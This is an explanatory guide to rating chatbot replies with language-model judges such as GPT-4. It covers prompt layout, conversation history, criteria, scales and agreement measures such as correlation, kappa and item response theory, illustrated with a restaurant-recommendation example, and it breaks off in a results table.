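# Using GPT-4 to rate chatbot replies: prompts, rubrics and known biases

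## What it means to rate one reply in a conversation

Automatic dialogue evaluation means having a program, instead of a person, score what a chatbot writes. Researchers still treat human ratings as the standard, but they are expensive and slow to collect, and a team that changes its chatbot every week cannot recruit raters each time. Since 2023, teams have often used a large language model instead. They give this model, called the judge, a conversation, a candidate next reply and written instructions, and it returns a score. Much of the early work used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Newer models have since replaced it, but the basic set-up is the same.

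### What goes in and what comes out

The judge receives the conversation so far (the history) and the one generated reply it must score. Some tasks also include a fact that the reply should use. The judge outputs a number for each criterion, such as coherence or engagingness.

Take an invented conversation. A user mentions in the first message that they are vegetarian, chats for two turns about a new job, and then asks where to eat on Friday. Three candidate replies:

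- Reply A: "Try Green Table on Mill Street. Everything is vegetarian and they take bookings for Friday."
- Reply B: "Try Iron Grill on Mill Street. The steaks are superb and they take bookings for Friday."
- Reply C: "Sounds fun!"

Reply A is what the user needs. Reply B is just as fluent and would seem just as good to anyone who read only the last message, but a remark three messages earlier makes it wrong. Reply C is friendly and grammatical but useless to the user. All three should score well on fluency, but A should score far higher than B on coherence with the history. A single overall score would hide these differences, which is the main reason to score each criterion separately.

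### One reply or the whole conversation

A turn-level rating scores one reply given the conversation before it, while a dialogue-level rating scores the whole conversation. The two call for different questions because some qualities, such as diversity, make little sense for a single reply. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate prompt for each. The turn-level prompt shows the context and the response under separate headings and asks for ratings of relevance, specificity, interestingness, understandability and overall quality. The dialogue-level prompt shows the dialogue undivided and asks for ratings of coherence, engagingness, diversity, informativeness and overall quality.

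Ratings of single replies and ratings of whole conversations can rank the same speakers in opposite orders. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) collected human ratings of 124 conversations: 40 between a person and Google's chatbot Meena, 44 between a person and the chatbot Mitsuku, and 40 between two people. Five crowdworkers per conversation rated three replies and then the whole conversation. Meena's replies scored higher than the humans' for overall quality, 4.19 to 3.85 on a five-point scale, but the humans scored higher on whole conversations, 4.60 to 4.11. Meena's replies were specific and interesting, but its conversations lacked depth and variety. The paper also points out that a weaker reply can lead to a better conversation later.

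So a judge that rates at the wrong level gives a wrong answer even if it understands the conversation perfectly. Suppose the chatbot in the restaurant example was charming for three turns and then produced reply B. A dialogue-level rating might reasonably be 4 out of 5, while the turn-level rating of B should be close to the bottom of the scale. This mistake is easy to make because most of what the judge reads is history. In the Topical-Chat test set, described below, Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 236 words of history for every 22 words of reply. Only the instructions and the layout indicate which words to score. One of the grading prompts in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) addresses this by instructing the judge to focus on the assistant's answer to the second question.

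Most of the older research is turn-level, meaning that it rates single replies. Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set up a competition, described in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, to rate whole conversations on ten qualities, including empathy, trust and curiosity. The rules allowed only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The best entry, the organisers' own baseline, had an average correlation with human ratings of 0.17, though it reached 0.38 on overall quality. Because these models are small, we can infer little about frontier models from the result, but it does suggest that listing ten qualities in a prompt is not enough to get ten usable scores.

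### Scoring one reply or comparing two

In single scoring, the judge rates one reply on a scale. In pairwise comparison, it sees two replies to the same conversation history and picks the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* has prompts for both methods. Newer test sets also support both. For example, *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) introduced 600 human-rated dialogues in a single-rating version and a pairwise version.

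Pairwise comparison spares the judge from deciding what a 3 means, but it doesn't show how good either reply is. A judge choosing between the steakhouse and "Sounds fun!" has to name a winner even though neither reply is good, while single scoring can give both a 1. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Six replies to one history need six single scores, but comparing every pair takes fifteen comparisons. Pairwise data can still be used to test a judge that gives single scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) checks whether the preferred reply in each pair gets the higher score.

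### Why counting shared words fails

Before researchers used language models to score replies, they borrowed measures from machine translation. The best known is BLEU, which compares a generated text with a reference written by a person. It counts the sequences of one to four words that the two texts share, combines the counts into one number, and penalises texts that are too short. This is reasonable for translation, since two good translations of a sentence tend to have similar wording.

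Two good replies to the same message often share few words. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply declines and asks for something more active, while the chatbot's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both are sensible, but they have no words in common, so the chatbot's BLEU score, which measures overlap with the reference, is 0.

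The opposite error is just as easy to produce. With reply A as the reference, 10 of reply B's 16 words match, including the phrase "and they take bookings for Friday". A good answer such as "Lotus does a great mushroom curry" shares no words with reply A.

Liu and colleagues compared automatic scores for chatbot replies with ratings from 1 to 5 given by 25 volunteers, after dropping two who agreed poorly with the rest. For casual Twitter conversations, the four-word version of BLEU had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the human ratings. For technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, the correlation was 0.12, too low to distinguish from chance. When they split the volunteers into two random halves, the halves' ratings correlated at about 0.95 in both domains, so the low BLEU correlations were not due to people disagreeing about which replies were good.

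Simpler overlap measures can be gamed. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) tested a chatbot that always outputs the ten most common tokens in the data, which include full stops, commas and words like "the" and "that". It beat a trained model by 3.6 points on F-1, which counts shared words.

Reference-free scoring, which rates a reply without comparing it to a model answer, came before GPT-4. USR, for instance, is a set of small models that Mehri and Eskenazi trained to estimate how likely a reply's words are and how well it fits its context. In *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained one model, UniEval, to answer yes-or-no questions about a text. Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Scores from these systems agreed with human ratings better than BLEU scores did, but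 researchers had to build training data for them, including 30,000 artificial examples per criterion for UniEval.

That step became optional in 2023. Liu, Iter and colleagues, among others, described the criterion to GPT-4 in English and asked for a score (*G-EVAL*, 2023). Zhang and colleagues tested 30 language models as judges the same year. Word overlap is still a poor guide for the newest chatbots because many replies can suit one conversation, a reason given in 2016 and again in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026).

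### How people made the Topical-Chat ratings

To evaluate a judge, researchers need a set of replies that people have already scored. Work on GPT-4 as a judge of single replies most often uses Topical-Chat, which is named after a collection of about 11,000 conversations in which two people discuss a topic with the help of interesting facts. The ratings came later, from Mehri and Eskenazi's work on USR.

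Mehri and Eskenazi drew 60 conversation histories at random and gathered six replies to each, for a total of 360. Four of the six came from one small model run with four different settings. The fifth was what the person in the original conversation had said, and the sixth was a new reply that a person wrote for the study. Six dialogue researchers rated the replies, with three rating each one. Mehri and Eskenazi avoided crowdworkers because the instructions were long and they wanted the raters to discuss them. After a trial round on 30 replies, they revised the instructions and changed one scale from two points to three.

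Zhong and colleagues later renamed the criteria, and most papers now use their names:

| Name in later papers | Original name | Scale | Question to the raters | Correlation between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Natural | 1–3 | Would a person naturally say this? | 0.49 |
| Coherence | Maintains Context | 1–3 | Does it validly continue the conversation? | 0.56 |
| Engagingness | Interesting | 1–3 | Is it dull or interesting? | 0.58 |
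| Groundedness | Uses Knowledge | 0–1 | How well does it use the given fact? | 0.71 |

The raters also scored understandability (0–1) and overall quality (1–5), which studies of language-model judges often leave out.

The wide gap in quality between the human and machine replies in this set affects any result based on it. The newly written human replies averaged 4.80 for overall quality and the original human replies 4.25, while the four machine versions averaged between 2.29 and 2.76. A judge can get a decent correlation just by telling human writing from clumsy machine writing, which is much easier than ranking two modern chatbots. *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2024) makes the same criticism of most of the established sets. Its raters found no fluency problems in 100 dialogues by GPT-3.5, a newer model.

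The other is the wording of the instructions. For coherence, a 1 means the reply ignores the history or drastically changes the topic, and a 3 means it stays on topic and strongly acknowledges the history. Neither description mentions contradiction. Reply B, the steakhouse reply, is on topic, so a rater who followed the text could give it a 2 or even a 3. A high score for coherence on Topical-Chat is therefore weak evidence that a judge would notice the contradiction in Reply B.

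Other common test sets are FED (the set of 124 conversations with Meena, Mitsuku and humans) and those of the Dialogue System Technology Challenge (DSTC), a series of research competitions. *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleventh edition. It helps to check who did the rating. Zhang and colleagues used twelve sets but filled the gaps in them with scores from GPT-4, and GPT-4 supplied every score for five of their six dialogue-level sets.

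### Measuring agreement

Suppose people and a judge have scored the same five replies. The numbers are invented, and the judge's are averages over several runs.

| Reply | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

Three of the usual measures are correlations. They run from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement).

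**Pearson correlation** measures how close the points lie to a straight line. For each reply, we subtract from each score its own average and multiply the two differences. The products add up to 2.8. Dividing 2.8 by the square root of 10 × 1.18, where 10 and 1.18 are the two sums of squared differences, gives 0.82.

**Spearman correlation** does the same with ranks instead of scores, so only the order matters. The judge swaps replies 1 and 2 but ranks the rest correctly, which gives 0.90.

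**Kendall correlation** compares how people and the judge order each pair of replies. Five replies make ten pairs. If people and the judge agree on the order of nine pairs and disagree on one, the correlation is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.80.

All three look good, but the judge is far too lenient and gave the worst reply a 4.0. Correlation doesn't measure leniency. **Cohen's kappa** detects it because it compares pass/fail verdicts and subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a reply passes if it scores 4 or above. People pass two of the five replies, the judge passes four, and their verdicts match on three, or 0.60. Two raters who passed replies at random at those rates would agree 0.44 of the time, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or 0.29. This judge is adequate for ranking replies but not for blocking bad ones.

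Plain kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as the same disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5, which is why Mehri and Eskenazi reported correlations. Weighted kappa avoids this by penalising larger gaps more. *ToolTurns* (2026) reports a plain kappa of 0.68 between judge and people on whether an agent completed its task, and a weighted kappa of 0.53 on the quality of the dialogue. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which rates whole dialogues with coding agents, reports weighted kappas of 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence.

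In the Topical-Chat table, two experts correlated at only 0.49 on naturalness. Figures like this are a useful reference point for a judge's score, but they aren't an upper limit. Studies compare a judge with the average of three raters, and averaging cancels some of each rater's quirks, so a judge can agree with the average better than the raters agree with one another.

The correlation reported for a judge also depends on how the study pools the replies. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, calculated the Pearson correlation for a ChatGPT judge's groundedness ratings on Topical-Chat in two ways. The correlation was 0.311 when calculated once over all 360 replies, and 0.685 when calculated separately for the six replies to each history and then averaged over the histories. A judge whose scores run high on one topic and low on another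 does badly on the first calculation but can still do well on the second, so figures from two papers are comparable only if both pooled the replies the same way.

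## Describing the task and laying out the conversation

A judge model's only information about a conversation is what its prompt contains. It cannot scroll up to earlier messages, ask the chatbot to clarify a reply or look up a restaurant the chatbot recommended. Some published judge prompts have left out text needed to rate the replies.

### The parts of the prompt

Judge prompts tend to have the same parts in much the same order. The templates in Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* open with a persona and a description of the task, continue with the criteria and scale, and end with the user's input and the reply under separate headings. Google requires the criteria, scale and inputs, while worked examples and evaluation steps are optional.

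The prompt usually states the judge's role in one sentence. Google calls its judge an "expert evaluator", and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* uses "impartial judge". The wording of the role probably matters little, but it helps to tell the model that its job is to grade, since it may otherwise continue the chat it was given.

The prompt should next specify what to rate. "Rate the response" is enough when the prompt holds only one response. In the restaurant example, the chatbot has written three messages before the one being tested, so the prompt should identify the message to score and make clear that the earlier messages are only background.

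Each message in the conversation history needs a speaker label. Numbering the messages also helps, because the judge can then cite "message 1" in its explanation. The multi-turn prompts for MT-Bench put a marker line before and after each conversation and a heading above every message. These boundaries matter most when messages are long or contain their own headings.

The reply under test then gets its own heading. Some prompts instead leave it at the end of the history. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) did this with a judge based on GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, and told it to evaluate the assistant's last reply. This works unless a script appends an extra exchange, which would make the judge rate the wrong reply. A separate heading prevents that error.

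Supporting facts also go under a separate heading, so that the judge doesn't mistake them for something the user said. They may be passages the chatbot drew on or things it knew about the user. *TREC iKAT 2023* (Aliannejadi, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, 2024) describes a test collection for search chatbots that have a profile of their user. In its example, three people ask about alternatives to cow's milk. One is a strict vegan, one wants plenty of calcium with little harm to the environment, and one was recently diagnosed with diabetes. An answer that suits one may not suit the others, and a judge couldn't tell without the profiles.

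The last part is the output format, which lets a program find the score. The MT-Bench prompts ask for the verdict or rating inside double square brackets. In tests of several pairwise prompts, GPT-4 never broke the format, and GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 broke it in at most 3.8% of cases. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, broke it in 22.5% to 78.8% of cases, depending on the prompt. It wrote sentences such as "Answer A is better than answer B", which a simple script cannot parse. A script should count and report such answers, because dropping them changes which replies the average covers.

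### A prompt for the restaurant example

Here is a complete prompt for reply B, the steakhouse recommendation. In a real prompt, each message in the history would have its own line.

> You are grading one reply written by a restaurant chatbot. Use the conversation as background. Rate only the text under REPLY TO RATE. Do not rate the chatbot's earlier messages, and do not answer the user yourself.
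>
> CRITERION: Coherence, from 1 to 5. Does the reply fit what the user has said, both in the last message and in earlier ones? 1 means it conflicts with something important the user said. 5 means it fits everything relevant.
>
> CONVERSATION SO FAR: (1, user) "Hi! I've just moved here. I'm vegetarian, so I cook a lot." (2, chatbot) "Welcome! What brought you to town?" (3, user) "A new job at the hospital." (4, chatbot) "Congratulations! How is it going?" (5, user) "Great so far, but the shifts are long." (6, chatbot) "I hope you get some rest this weekend." (7, user) "Me too. Where should I eat on Friday?"
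>
> FACTS THE CHATBOT HAD: Green Table, Mill Street: vegetarian restaurant, takes bookings for Friday. Iron Grill, Mill Street: steakhouse, takes bookings for Friday.
>
> REPLY TO RATE: "Try Iron Grill on Mill Street. The steaks are superb and they take bookings for Friday."
>
> OUTPUT: Explain your rating in one or two sentences. Then write "Rating:" and a whole number from 1 to 5 on the last line.

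A full rubric would also describe the scores in between. To score replies A and C, the script changes only the text under REPLY TO RATE, so any difference in score comes from the replies or from the judge's randomness.

According to the facts, Iron Grill exists and takes bookings for Friday, so reply B should do reasonably well on groundedness. Only message 1 shows what is wrong with reply B, so the script has to send GPT-4 more than the last message.

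### How much history to show

The safest default is to show the rater the conversation up to and including the message that the reply answers. People rate more generously when they see less than that. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, took replies from 40 conversations in which one person recommends films to another. Three crowdworkers per reply judged whether the recommendation was relevant, after seeing none, part or all of the earlier conversation. Those who saw none of it called more replies relevant, probably because they had no evidence that the replies were irrelevant. They also agreed with one another less. Cohen's kappa was 0.53 with no history, 0.61 with part of it and 0.70 with all of it.

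Shil and Samui made a similar comparison with their GPT-4o judge. They used MT-Bench, which has 80 two-turn questions, and MultiChallenge, whose longer conversations test whether a chatbot keeps track of earlier details. They also wrote conversations with planted contradictions and changes of topic. For these they report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if the judge catches most of the errors and raises few false alarms.

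| GPT-4o judge | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation with people, single replies, MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Spearman correlation with people, single replies, MultiChallenge | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Mean F1 for contradictions and drift | 47.8 | 60.4 |

Including the conversation history helped on every measure, but the two prompts also differed in their rubrics. With the first prompt, the judge rated a response given the user's prompt, and a 1 meant "unhelpful, off-topic, or incorrect". With the second, it rated the current response given the full conversation so far. A 1 then also covered replies that were "contradictory with the conversation", and a 5 required consistency. Some of the gain may therefore come from the new rubric. The human raters were told to judge whole conversations and to consider whether later replies respected earlier commitments, which also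 favours the judge with history.

The F1 figures need more caution. The set has only six conversations. Five each contain one kind of planted error, and in the sixth the user legitimately changes their mind. Shil and Samui designed the set around the error types that their own rival method looks for. That method, which scored 79.8, stores the claims made in a conversation as a graph and checks new replies against it.

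A score of 47.8 also looks too high for a judge that isn't given the earlier statement. The likely explanation is that some of the planted errors can be detected without it. For example, the claim that watering decreases soil moisture is wrong whatever came before, whereas changing "I own 3 dogs" to "I own 1 dog" is recognizable as an error only from the earlier message. On changed numbers, the judge scored 34 without the history and 47 with it, so GPT-4o still made many mistakes when it was given both numbers. A newer judge may do better, but a team that cares about contradictions should test for them rather than assume that a full history is enough.

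Including the conversation history also makes rating slower and more expensive. In a run of 1,000 replies, it raised the bill from $12.40 to $27.10 and the time per reply from 0.9 to 1.4 seconds. For most teams this is worth it, because the judge can then see details from earlier in the conversation, such as the word "vegetarian".

If a conversation is too long to include, a shorter version can work. In a second experiment, Siro and colleagues replaced the history with the user's first request or stated preference. The ratings were about as consistent as with the whole conversation, and the raters needed much less effort. This worked because people in these conversations usually state their taste early and stick to it. It would also work in the restaurant example, where the user mentions being vegetarian in message 1, but not if the user first mentioned it in message 5.

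Siro and colleagues also gave raters text written by GPT-4, and the kind of text affected the ratings. Raters called 60% of the replies relevant when they had a summary of the conversation, and 52.5% when they had a statement of what the user wanted. A team comparing scores should therefore shorten every history in the same way.

### Keeping the conversation in one piece

A judge can lose track of a poorly laid out conversation even when it has all the text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* compares two ways of showing GPT-4 two assistants' answers to a question and its follow-up. One design split the two turns into two prompts. The other put both complete conversations into one prompt, with an instruction to focus on the second question.

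With the split prompts, GPT-4 had trouble finding what an assistant had said earlier. In one case, the user asked for five ways to turn famous artworks into children's activities, then for a concrete plan for "your second example". Assistant A's second example was Salvador Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*, and A wrote a plan for it. GPT-4 used Assistant B's list instead, took the second example to be the *Mona Lisa*, and declared B the winner.

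The single prompt greatly reduced the problem, although the paper doesn't give a count for either design. It reports that GPT-4's pairwise verdicts, excluding ties, matched human experts' 85% of the time on both the first and second turns. If the second-turn verdicts came from the single prompt, as seems likely, follow-up questions were no harder for GPT-4 to judge than opening ones when the whole conversation was in one prompt.

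Single scoring avoids this mix-up because the prompt includes only one assistant's replies. But the judge still needs the chatbot's earlier answer. For example, it can't check whether the chatbot wrote a plan for its second example unless the prompt includes the list of examples.

### Messages that come after the reply

Logged conversations usually continue after the reply being tested, but the judge should normally not see the rest, even as evidence of how the reply was received. The chatbot wrote its reply without knowing what would come next, and a fair judge works from the same information. Shil and Samui formally require that the score for a turn depend only on the conversation up to that turn.

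Suppose the chatbot sends reply A and the user answers, "I went there yesterday. Anywhere else?" Reply A was still a good answer to the question, but a judge that reads the follow-up may mark it down. The comparison with the other candidates, replies B and C, would also be unfair because the chatbot never sent them, so they have no follow-up.

Real follow-ups often contain information of this kind. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected messages in which users corrected a chatbot, complained or asked again. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and only later says it should be vegan. They used a language model to classify each message by whether it contained something useful that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model classified only 47.9% of the messages this way. A person who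 checked 165 of its classifications agreed with 86.1%.

For some questions, showing the judge the user's next message does help, because it shows whether the user got what they wanted. Siro and colleagues showed this follow-up to people rating usefulness but not to people rating relevance. With no conversation history, the usefulness raters agreed better (a kappa of 0.64, against 0.53 for relevance), which Siro and colleagues attribute to the follow-up. With the full history, agreement on usefulness fell to 0.56 while agreement on relevance rose to 0.70. Some follow-ups were hard to interpret, for instance when the user responded to a recommendation by naming a different film they planned to watch. The two tasks also had different questions and scales, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the follow-up. A team that wants to know how users reacted can show the judge the follow-up,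 but it should report the result as a separate score.

This applies only to messages after the reply under test. A complaint about an earlier reply is part of the history for the next reply, and the judge needs it. In the main experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a model revised each flawed answer twice, once with the user's complaint and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions and saw the user's original question but not the complaint.

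The most informative cases are those where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, so the judge should always have preferred that revision. The table shows how often the judge did, counting ties as failures.

| Model that wrote the revisions | Planted errors, simulated complaints | Complaints from real users |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model | 80.9% | 54% |

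The figures for real users are not very reliable. A language model decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and its decisions on real complaints agreed poorly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24). The results for planted errors are more trustworthy, with a kappa of 0.81. That model was given a description of the correct fix, while the judge in the comparison was not. A strong judge can apparently verify a correction when its prompt explains what was wrong, but often overlooks the correction when it has to find the error itself.

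### When the instructions and the input don't match

Some prompts tell the judge to consider text they don't include. Aliannejadi and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate the naturalness of replies from 0 to 4. A reply gets a 0 if it doesn't sound like what a human would say "given the conversation", but GPT-4 received only the instructions and the reply. For groundedness, it also received the passages the reply was based on.

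The results suggest that a judge that can't see the conversation may overrate the naturalness of irrelevant replies. One system averaged 2.90 out of 4 for naturalness but only 0.35 for relevance, where the best system scored 2.92. A fluent reply that has little to do with the conversation is not a natural thing to say in it, but GPT-4 could only assess the fluency. Aliannejadi and colleagues tried several set-ups and kept the one that agreed best with their own labels, so leaving out the conversation may have been sensible, but in that case the scale shouldn't have mentioned the conversation.

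Software can cause the same problem without anyone noticing. Comet's *Dialogue helpfulness* documents a ready-made judge in Opik, the company's evaluation tool. The judge rewards replies that use the available context, but it reads only the "output" field. The software also accepts a "conversation" field but ignores it. If a developer puts reply B in "output" and the seven earlier messages in "conversation", the judge will still return a score, but without taking into account that the user is vegetarian. Comet explains this on the page and recommends putting the whole conversation in "output", with the final message labeled as the latest reply.

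Google's basic template for scoring the coherence of a single reply has one field for the user's prompt and one for the response. A team that keeps the conversation history in a separate column has to add a field for it, and Google Cloud advises telling the judge how to use it.

Published prompts can also differ from their descriptions. The appendix of *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* gives the multi-turn pairwise prompt without the instruction to focus on the second question. Anyone who copies the prompt should add that instruction.

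These mistakes are hard to spot from the scores, which can look normal. The best check is to print the exact text sent to the judge, with every field filled in, and read several examples in full. In the restaurant example, message 1 should contain the word "vegetarian". The reply should appear once, under its own heading, and the prompt should contain no messages that came after it. The prompt should also include every text that the criteria mention.

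Changing message 1 from "I'm vegetarian" to "I love steak" can then show whether the judge uses what it receives. If it does, reply B's score should rise. Printing the longest conversation in the data is also useful, because software that trims prompts to fit a length limit may cut the oldest messages first, and the oldest message is the one that matters in this example.

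## Choosing the criteria and the scale

With the restaurant prompt above, the judge gives one score, for coherence. A judge can return several scores, and the choice of criteria determines which mistakes show up in the results.

### Splitting the question

"Does this reply fit?" combines several questions. The table lists six of them separately and gives invented scores from 1 to 5 for reply A (the vegetarian restaurant), reply B (the steakhouse) and reply C ("Sounds fun!").

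| Criterion | Question for the judge | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does it respond to the last message? | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Consistency | Does it agree with the earlier conversation? | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Groundedness | Do the chatbot's facts support its claims? | 5 | 4 | – |
| Naturalness | Would a person word it this way? | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Specificity | Does it contain details that suit this request? | 5 | 5 | 1 |
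| Interest | Does it give the user something worth reading? | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Reply B loses a point for groundedness because the chatbot's facts don't include the quality of the steaks. Reply C makes no claims, so the criterion doesn't apply to it. Under the Topical-Chat definition, however, groundedness is how well a reply uses the given fact, so C would get the lowest score. A rubric should therefore include instructions for cases where a criterion doesn't apply.

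If the judge gave only an overall score, B and C might both get a 2, and the team wouldn't see that B fails on consistency and C on relevance. Averaging the separate scores is worse, because B's five good scores bring its average to 4.0 even though its inconsistency makes the reply useless. The team can avoid this by failing any reply that scores 1 on consistency, whatever its other scores.

Few teams need all six criteria. A criterion is useful only if the chatbot's replies differ on it, so the useful criteria change as chatbots improve. Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024), in *SODA-EVAL*, read 100 dialogues written by GPT-3.5 and found coherence problems in 14% of cases, failures of common sense in 12% and repetition in 8%, but almost no problems with relevance or fluency. An earlier analysis of chatbots from before 2022 had found relevance problems in 48%. A recent chatbot will probably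 score near the maximum for fluency on almost every reply. Reading a hundred of the chatbot's replies before writing the rubric is an easy way to find out which criteria matter.

### Asking for several scores at once

The cheapest way to get several scores is to request them in one call. *LLM-Eval* (Lin and Chen, 2023) does this for content, grammar, relevance and appropriateness. Its prompt contains the conversation, the reply and a template that lists each criterion with its range, and the judge fills in the four numbers. The template hardly defines the criteria. Its only description of content is "content score in the range of 0 to 100".

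Lin and Chen compared a scale from 0 to 5, with one decimal place, to one from 0 to 100 in whole numbers. They ran most of their tests with Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, and none with GPT-4. On data from the tenth Dialogue System Technology Challenge, the average Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.378 for the short scale and 0.376 for the long one. The best entry in the challenge reached 0.310.

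The scales differed more on individual test sets. The short scale did better for overall quality on Topical-Chat (0.583 against 0.499), while the long scale did better on PersonaChat (0.515 against 0.480), a similar set in which speakers have short personal profiles. These results give no reason to expect more information from a range of 0 to 100 than from the short scale.

Overlapping criteria are another problem. A single fault would probably give Reply C low scores on content, relevance and appropriateness, which could be mistaken for three separate faults. Scores written in one answer can also influence one another, which is a reason to pay for a separate prompt for each criterion.

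### When the judge mixes up criteria

Even separate prompts don't guarantee independent scores. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this by damaging good texts in 18 ways. Each kind of damage should lower the score for one criterion, and for any broader criterion that includes it, but not change the other scores. They used 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data tables.

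The table shows how many points GPT-3.5's average scores fell for four kinds of damage. Bold marks the criterion that the damage targets.

| Damage | Grammar | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | **3.68** | 2.52 |
| Spelling mistakes | **3.65** | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | **0.15** | 0.14 | 0.14 |
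| A missing sentence | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | **0.11** |

GPT-3.5 took almost three points off the grammar score when a text had a wrong fact but perfect grammar. It also barely changed its scores when sentences were shuffled or missing, even when the prompt asked about coherence or informativeness. GPT-4, which Hu and colleagues tested on a fifth of the data, was better at lowering the scores that should fall but worse at keeping the others unchanged.

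Longer definitions of the criteria hardly helped. Hu and colleagues wrote several versions of each criterion, from little more than its name to a scale with all five levels described. GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same scores with all of them, apparently because it relied mainly on the name. Definitions did matter for unusual terms such as "non-hallucination". Telling the models to consider only the stated criterion brought slight and unstable gains. Having them list the relevant problems first, or check their own ratings against the criterion, generally had no significant effect.

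Newer judges may do better than these 2023 models, and none of the texts were chatbot replies. But the result is a reason to be careful with the restaurant scores. The steakhouse recommendation may lower reply B's score for naturalness as well as consistency, although its wording is fine. If both scores drop after an update to the chatbot, a single problem may be the cause.

The name of a criterion also matters. The restaurant prompt uses "coherence" to mean agreement with everything the user has said, but in work on summaries the word often means how well the sentences follow one another. If a judge relies on the name, "consistency with the conversation" is safer.

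### Describing the points on the scale

Many prompts give only the ends of a scale. The single-scoring prompt for MT-Bench asks for a rating from 1 to 10 without defining a 4 or a 7, so the judge has to decide how bad a mistake must be to cost three points. A scale with fewer points is easier to describe in full. For the restaurant chatbot, it could read:

> CONSISTENCY WITH THE CONVERSATION
>
> 1: The reply conflicts with something the user or the chatbot said earlier.
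>
> 2: The reply conflicts with nothing, but overlooks an earlier detail that should have changed it.
>
> 3: The reply conflicts with nothing and takes account of every earlier detail that matters.

Reply B gets a 1 on this scale, whereas the three-point Topical-Chat scale for coherence would allow a 2 or a 3.

The description of each score can also refer to how serious a reply's problems are. Mendonça and colleagues gave human raters a five-point scale. A 5 is a perfect reply, and a 4 may have a minor flaw, such as a small typo, that doesn't affect its quality. A 3 has problems that moderately reduce the quality, a 2 has major problems, and a 1 has several major problems that severely affect the conversation.

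The descriptions of the points on a scale must run in order from worst to best. In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) asked whether a conversation had a suitable number of turns. Answer 1 meant that fewer would be better, 2 that more would be better, and 3 that the number was reasonable. Too many turns is not worse than too few, so an average of these answers means little. Hashemi and colleagues point out this flaw.

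In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) varied the prompt and the scale on Topical-Chat to find out how much such details matter. They tested seven judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and models from the Llama 4 and Qwen3 families.

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. Here each reply has a hidden quality θ, and each version of the prompt plays the part of an exam question. The probability that a reply gets a score of at least k is

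P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

The threshold β_k is the quality at which a reply has an even chance of scoring k or more. The parameter α sets how sharply the judge separates replies on either side of that threshold. Suppose α is 2 and the threshold for a 3 is 0.5. A reply of quality 1 then has a 0.73 probability of scoring at least 3, and a reply of quality 0 has a 0.27 probability.

Choi and colleagues used the model to calculate two figures. For the first, they made trivial changes to the prompt, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms. They then measured how tightly replies with the same score clustered in hidden quality under each version, and how much this varied between versions. They accept a variation of up to 0.10. The second, reliability, is the share of the variation in estimated quality that comes from differences between replies rather than uncertainty in the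 estimates. They accept 0.70 or more.

The table gives both figures for GPT-4o, with variation first and reliability second.

| Prompt and scale | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 3 points | 0.28 / 0.57 | 0.14 / 0.84 | 0.52 / 0.72 |
| Detailed instructions, 3 points | 0.10 / 0.83 | 0.10 / 0.78 | 0.16 / 0.69 |
| Detailed instructions and reasoning, 3 points | 0.01 / 0.85 | 0.10 / 0.79 | 0.06 / 0.73 |
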